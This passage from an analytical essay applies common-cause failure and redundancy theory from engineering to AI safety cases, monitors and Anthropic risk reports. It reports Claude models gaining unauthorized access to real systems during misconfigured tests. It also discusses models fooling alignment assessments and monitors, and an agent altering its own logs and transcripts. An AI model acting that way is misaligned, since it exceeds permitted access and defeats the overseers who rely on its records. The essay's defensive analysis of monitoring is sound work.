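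Bloomfield and Rushby also recalculate part of an AI safety case, for the claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and take the system offline. Confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so confidence in the claim is their product, 22%. Every step is necessary, so the steps are not legs, and multiplying the doubts as if they were would wrongly give 96%.

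### Why a flawed argument acts like a common cause

The limit p in Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula is an example of a more general problem with very small risks. Ord and colleagues let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to P(X), so the overall estimate should be about a thousand times the reported one. Improving the report's calculation cannot bring P(X) below one in a million.

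One in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe how physicists estimated that a particle collider at Brookhaven had less than a two in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. The physicists' analysis took about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The safety argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, but it depended on more assumptions.

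The floor has the same mathematical form as the shared term in the beta factor model. In both, adding safeguards shrinks one part of the total but not the other. One flaw that can create such a floor is a wrong assumption that the defenses are independent, as in the earlier example of six defenses.

A second argument can lower the floor if its flaws are separate. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose a second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe still has a one in 1,000 chance if both are:

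| Arguments | Chance that all are flawed | Estimated risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two, a tenth of flaws shared | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Two, independent | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Sharing just a tenth of the flaws makes the estimate about 50 times as high as it would be with independent arguments.

Separating an argument's theory, model and calculations, as Ord and colleagues do, helps find shared flaws. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, which is far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A second team building another model of a cooling planet could have caught an arithmetic mistake but not the missing theory. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider did better by using three successive arguments about black holes: they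 would decay; if they didn't, they couldn't shed their electric charge; and if they could, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that we still observe. The third argument relies on astronomical observations that the first doesn't need, although all three appear in the same paper and could contain related mistakes.

Bloomfield and colleagues calculate how confident an expert must be to support a claim of a low failure rate. Suppose an expert has doubt x about whether a system's failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as x + y − xy. An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses can therefore guarantee only that this chance is at most about 1.1%. To guarantee a chance of at most one in 1,000, the expert could claim a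 failure rate below one in 10,000, but would have to be 99.91% sure of that stronger claim. The worst case is often too pessimistic, but a less cautious estimate needs evidence about how badly the system could perform if the expert is wrong.

### Anthropic's four arguments about hidden misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an unusually explicit set of legs. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behavior generally, whereas context-dependent misalignment appears only in some situations. The report has four arguments for the claim:

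| Source of the argument | How likely such misalignment is, by this argument |
| --- | --- |
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training processes used for these models | somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | unlikely |
| Overall claim | very unlikely |

The overall claim is stronger than what any of the four arguments supports alone, so it depends on the arguments adding something to one another. If they overlapped completely, the overall claim could be no stronger than the conclusion of the best argument, which is "unlikely".

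Some invented figures show how much the overlap matters. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the doubts are independent, multiplying them gives a 0.09% chance of hidden misalignment. If they overlap completely, the chance is 10%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one assumption behind all four arguments is false, and a 50% chance of hidden misalignment if it is. The total chance of hidden misalignment is then at least 2.5%. If the individual figures stay at 10% and 30%, the total is about 2.5%, which is 28 times the estimate for independent doubts.

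The four arguments seem to share at least these assumptions, though not equally:

- Models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. The alignment assessment depends on this directly. The good record of earlier models does too, insofar as it consists of test results, and the training experiments need researchers to recognize misalignment when they have produced it.
- Models have no important hidden abilities. A model that could secretly plan around the tests would weaken the alignment assessment, and an earlier model with such abilities might have gained an undeserved good record.
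- New models resemble those already studied. The first two arguments need this most. The third needs it to the extent that researchers learned from older models what a training process does.
- Tests and training ran as intended, and the records are complete. All four arguments rely on records of some kind.

Anthropic addresses several of these. Another of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report's limitations include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale. Listing these is useful, but an estimate of the combined risk also has to account for how much the four arguments would weaken together if one of these possibilities were true.

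Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, states one shared assumption as a separate claim. The report argues from prior expectations and from an alignment assessment, then argues separately that the model cannot undermine that assessment, including a discussion of evaluation awareness. This separate claim is much like Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claim. It supports the alignment assessment, but a mistake about evaluation awareness could also affect the argument from prior expectations, which draws on experience with earlier models.

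That argument has another weakness. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used the record of Opus 4.6 and older models as evidence about the new model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this evidence weak and reports that Anthropic admits it is.

The August report seems to allow for dependence between misalignment and the measures meant to limit its harm. It rates catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment as likely to be mitigated, but catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as only somewhat likely to be mitigated. The lower rating makes sense because a model that had fooled the alignment assessment would probably also be better than average at fooling monitors.

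### When the assumptions behind the tests were false

Events in 2026 showed that the fourth assumption can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations, and comparing the four with each other would not have revealed this coupling factor.

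Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is substantial evidence, but if Claude tends to overlook certain kinds of misbehavior by other Claude models, a larger search with the same reviewer would overlook them too.

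In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. One set of findings lowered confidence in the overall conclusion, as one would expect if the arguments supporting it were connected.

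Outside review can add another check, but its independence depends on what the reviewers can see. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came with one review from inside Anthropic and one from METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although METR says that nothing was removed and that the conclusions didn't change. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in the reasoning, but if a test was set up wrongly and the report doesn't mention it, their review will repeat the mistake. Access to the underlying records makes a difference. For example, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic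 discovered the transcripts missing from its first search.

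## What reduces shared failure, and can another defense backfire?

Engineers can prevent shared failures by removing either root causes or coupling factors. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that removing root causes, for example by installing sturdier parts, also prevents components from failing separately. Removing a coupling factor leaves each component about as likely to fail as before, but fewer of the failures coincide.

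### How engineers keep duplicates apart

One way to reduce shared failure is physical separation. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that US regulators require designers to separate the engines on a wing and enclose them in casings that can contain broken fan blades. But separation doesn't help when the cause surrounds the whole aircraft. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Indonesia and lost all four engines. They restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud.

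Using different designs can also reduce shared failure. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers. One shut down when its software produced a number too big to handle, and the other did the same a few milliseconds later. A backup with a different design might have survived. But if engineers share the same idea of normal conditions, their designs will fail in the same abnormal conditions. Downer gives the example of a 20-pound swan, which will stress any engine built to withstand 4-pound birds.

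Designers can also give duplicates different inputs. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS, so a fault in one signal needn't affect the others. Airlines also divide maintenance between different workers. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same workers refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the rings that prevent leaks, and several engines failed in flight. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same job on each engine.

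Staggered testing shortens the time a shared fault stays hidden. Suppose staff test each of two pumps once a year, and a fault disables both at a random moment. If they test both pumps on the same day, they find the fault after six months on average. If they test one pump every six months, alternating between them, and check the other whenever they find a fault, the average falls to three months. Staggering also makes it harder to repeat one mistake on every component in a single day, as happened when staff drained all their generators' fuel tanks.

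All of these measures cost money, and different designs also need separate spare parts and training. Some industries avoid them because the extra complexity leads to maintenance errors.

### From good practice to a lower beta factor

In 1987 Humphreys proposed a checklist that turns such measures into a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. Engineers grade a system from "a" (worst) to "e" (best) on eight items, including separation, similarity, procedures and training. Each grade has a score, and the sum of the scores divided by 50,000 is the beta factor:

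| Grade on all eight items | Beta factor |
| --- | --- |
| a | 30% |
| b | 7.3% |
| c | 1.75% |
| d | 0.42% |
| e | 0.10% |

One neglected measure can cancel the benefit of several good ones, because each step in grade changes a measure's score by roughly a factor of four and the worst grades dominate the sum. If a system has a "c" on everything, raising separation to "e" lowers beta only from 1.75% to 1.5%, while lowering it to "a" raises beta to 6.3%.

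The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 yes-or-no questions, including 20 about physical design and 10 about human factors. Each "yes" earns points toward a lower beta. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticisms that many questions are ambiguous even to the system's designers, that the scores look somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained, and that improving on one or a few questions doesn't change beta.

The scores rest mainly on expert judgment. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the model. Nine of them derive beta from experts' assessments of a system's protections and need no failure records. Experts can disagree even about what counts as separate. US and European regulators had identically worded rules on segregating the Boeing 747-400's backup wiring, but the European regulators read them more strictly, and Boeing had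 to redesign the wiring to satisfy those regulators.

Comparing many plants' scores with their later shared failures would be a better basis. An international project has collected records of such failures since 1994, which might make this possible. For AI, a checklist would help find coupling factors, but any scores would be guesses.

### The same measures for AI

**Using different training methods** helps if the methods fail under different conditions, as human feedback and representation engineering partly do in Dung and Mai's table. A flaw from pretraining could still affect every method that developers apply afterward. Replacing pretraining would remove more of this dependence, but the resulting system would probably be less capable and take years to develop.

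The evidence that using different base models reduces shared failure is mixed. Among the AI judges described earlier, pairing a leading model with an open-weight one made errors much less correlated, but pairing leading models from different companies didn't. A competitor's model therefore may not be an independent monitor, and a developer would have to send the competitor confidential data to use it. The developer could run an open model instead, but it may be less accurate.

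Giving monitors different kinds of information can reduce shared failure. If three monitors all read an AI agent's written reasoning, they can all miss a plan that the agent doesn't write down. A record of network connections would still show unexpected traffic. Such a record could have helped in the Anthropic cybersecurity tests that a configuration error connected to the internet, because it doesn't depend on what the model or its monitor believes about the test. But different kinds of information can still share a weakness. An agent with administrator rights might alter both the network log and its own transcript, so the log needs to be on a machine that the agent can't control. Keeping the log also requires storage, reduces privacy and takes staff time, since someone has to investigate a lot of harmless traffic.

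**Tests held in reserve.** Developers can keep some tests out of training, so that training doesn't teach a model to pass them. The benefit depends on what they do when a model fails. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a reserved test catches 60% of those without flagging any safe ones. If developers discard every model that fails and train a new one from scratch, 9% of the models they accept are dangerous. If they instead adjust each failed model until it passes, and half of the adjusted models are still dangerous, 14% of the models they accept are dangerous. Starting again is safer but requires another training run.

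A reserve can also fail unnoticed. US regulators criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control system because its backup part was so rarely used that it could break without anyone knowing. Developers therefore need to occasionally try a reserved test on models they have deliberately made dangerous.

AI developers can stagger updates too. A developer that releases a new model could keep the old monitor running for a few weeks before replacing it, so that a flaw in the new base model would not reach both the model and its monitor at once. The developer would have to run two monitors for a while, and the old one may be poor at interpreting a much more capable model.

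### When a weaker defense adds more

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks, and its developer can add one of two monitors. The strong monitor misses only 5% of all attacks, but it resembles the filter and misses 40% of those that get past it. The weak monitor misses 30% of attacks, whether or not the filter has caught them:

| Added to the filter | Misses among all attacks | Misses among attacks that pass the filter | Attacks that get past everything |
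| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | – | 10% |
| Strong monitor, similar to the filter | 5% | 40% | 4% |
| Weak monitor, independent | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Weak monitor, somewhat similar | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Strong and independent weak monitors | – | – | 1.2% |

The independent weak monitor is more useful even though it misses six times as many attacks in an ordinary test. The difference comes from the third column, which testing each monitor by itself doesn't measure. The advantage is also fragile, because the strong monitor is better if the weak one misses more than 40% of the attacks that pass the filter. The last row assumes that the weak monitor's misses are independent of the other two defenses together.

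These numbers also affect where to spend money. The strong monitor misses 5% of attacks, and the filter misses most of the same ones, which make up 4% of all attacks. Fixing the monitor's other misses would cut its miss rate by a fifth in tests but wouldn't stop any more attacks, because the filter already stops those. But if the filter might fail completely, the strong monitor is the better backup, because it would let through 5% of attacks instead of 30%.

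### Three ways that redundancy backfires

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could reduce security. He gave three reasons: an added component can cause a failure that disables the whole system, people do less when they expect others to do the work, and people take greater risks when they feel protected.

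**An added component can cause a shared failure.** One of Sagan's cases is the Boeing 777. Boeing argued that it was safer with two engines than with four, because more engines mean more chances for one to fail catastrophically. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary, very unreliable aircraft. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and the plane can fly on a single engine. Working this out gives:

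| Engines | All fail | At least one explodes | Plane lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Adding a second engine makes the plane much safer, but each engine after that makes it more dangerous. Just as an added engine could explode, an added guard could help the attackers. An AI monitor could also add danger if it had access to secret data or the power to change other systems, because someone who took control of it could do damage that would be impossible without it. A monitor that can only raise an alarm carries less of this risk.

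**People may rely on one another.** Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but one crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have found the fault.

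How much harm this does depends on its strength, which nobody has measured for guards. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaces the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If the guards succeed whenever at least one of them does, and their failures are otherwise independent, their combined effectiveness is:

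| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard is useless, and six guards provide no protection. Bunn finds this less plausible than multiplication, because many facilities with long experience use large numbers of guards. Bunn adds that larger groups can be more effective per person. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no chance of defeating. With a larger force, a facility can also require two people for critical tasks, which makes an insider less dangerous.

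**People may take greater risks.** NASA knew before the Challenger disaster that the space shuttle's O-ring seals were a problem, but each ring had a backup and no failure had yet breached both. The same could happen with AI defenses. Suppose a developer has one defense that fails 10% of the time and adds two more with the same failure rate. Assuming independence, the developer calculates a 0.1% chance that all three fail and feels safe enough to release a system that could do ten times as much damage. If the beta factor is 10%, all three fail 1.07% of the time, so the expected damage is 7% higher than with the original system and a single defense.

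*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. As the force grew, insiders made security fall, and officials responded by hiring still more guards. Reliance on others wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Greater risk-taking didn't reduce security by itself but left the system more vulnerable to insiders. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and aren't measurements of real guards.

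Norman adds a fourth mechanism, in which conscientious workers disable protections that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. AI developers should expect workers to disable a monitor, too, if it interrupts useful work too often.

### AI agents that check less in teams

Diffusion of responsibility is now a problem for AI agents as well as people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and setup.

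In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety goal and the cost goal.

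Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents, which means they missed 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's result on one task therefore didn't predict its result on the other.

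The transcripts suggest why. Each programmer worked on its own module, and teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, discover that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they had found it. Srinivasan and colleagues then tested how much of each setup's advantage over the basic team these three behaviors could explain:

| Setup, sepsis task | Gain over the basic team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
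| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the document, which set out safety requirements for the whole system and seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them test more. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although it left an 8-point gap on the news task with Opus 4.6. Adding separate agents, the other programmers or the manager as reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent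 ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' ethics score above the single agent's.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gap. An AI model labeled the behaviors after seeing each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels even though it had to quote the transcripts. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study covers only Claude models. Still, it is direct evidence that reviewers can add little if nobody is responsible for the whole system. Adding a safety lead worked, but a lead built from the same model may overlook the same dangers as the rest of the team.

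### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the idea of backfiring further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when four feet off the ground. The chalk would help the climber get higher, so the fall would be worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen.
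2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at that point.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. For example, suppose AI could do one unit of damage this year and 20% more each year after that. With a 50% chance of failure every year, the expected damage at the first failure is 1.25 units. A safety measure that halves the yearly chance to 25% doubles the expected damage to 2.5 units, because AI has more time to become powerful.

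The most important objection is that failure may not be certain. If the dangerous period lasts only ten years in this example, cutting the yearly chance from 50% to 25% still raises the expected damage, from 1.24 to 1.63 units. But cutting it to 2% lowers the expected damage to 0.46, because there would probably be no failure in those ten years. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief period when danger outpaces safety could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect failure eventually, but they don't show that it will happen before people stop building more powerful systems.

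In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objects that the climbing example doesn't fit the main measure safety advocates want, a pause in AI development, which is more like persuading the climber to stop. This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it, and Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research among the argument's possible implications. They also accept that handles fixed to the rock could be worth providing, because a falling climber could grab them. The argument is strongest against defenses whose main effect is to make developers confident enough to release something more powerful.

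It also counts only the damage at the first failure. A small early failure can teach people how to prevent later ones, but so can a near miss, which does no damage.

### Measuring dependence before an accident

The most direct method is to test defenses on the same cases. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 attacks on the filter and the strong monitor described above. About 100 get past the filter, and the monitor misses 40 of those. If the two defenses failed independently, it would be expected to miss five. Even with only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's miss rate on attacks that pass the filter is roughly 30% to 50%, which clearly rules out independence. Testers could save money by running the monitor only on attacks that the filter has missed, but they would then need a separate sample to learn how well the monitor works if the filter breaks down.

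Testing defenses together can't establish extreme reliability, a limit that also applies to life-critical software. But these tests are much more useful when each defense fails several percent of the time, as in these examples.

Tests can also measure how people and AI agents affect one another. US nuclear facilities hold mock attacks with weapons like those used in laser tag, and Bunn proposes using these exercises to compare guard forces of different sizes. The guards know when an exercise is taking place, so the results may not show their tendency to rely on others. Bunn also wants independent teams to design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence of their own shirking. AI developers could also vary the number of reviewers and plant errors without announcing the test.

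A second method is to remove a shared input on purpose. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks. Developers hide the agent's written reasoning from all three, and two of them now miss 40% while the third still misses 10%. The first two depend on the same information, even if their errors looked unrelated before. Developers could do the same with a base model, an outside supplier or a set of training data. For routes to advanced AI, a company could hold one research team's compute constant for a year and see how much its methods still improve. These tests reveal dependence only on inputs that someone thinks to remove. They are also safer to run on a copy of the system than on defenses in use.

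Records of near misses can reveal causes of failure that nobody thought to test for. Each record should include which defenses failed, which one stopped the problem, and whether the failures had the same cause. Suppose three defenses each miss 10% of attacks overall. If 200 attacks get past the first defense, 60 of those get past the second, and 30 of those get past the third, then the second defense missed 30% of the attacks that reached it and the third missed 50%. Both rates would be near 10% if the defenses were independent. A company that counted only the 170 attacks stopped by the second and third defenses might conclude that its defenses were working well.

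The records will be incomplete if some attacks get past all three defenses unnoticed. Suppose a later audit finds another 30 such attacks. Then 90 attacks got past the first two defenses instead of 60, and the third defense missed two thirds of them instead of half.
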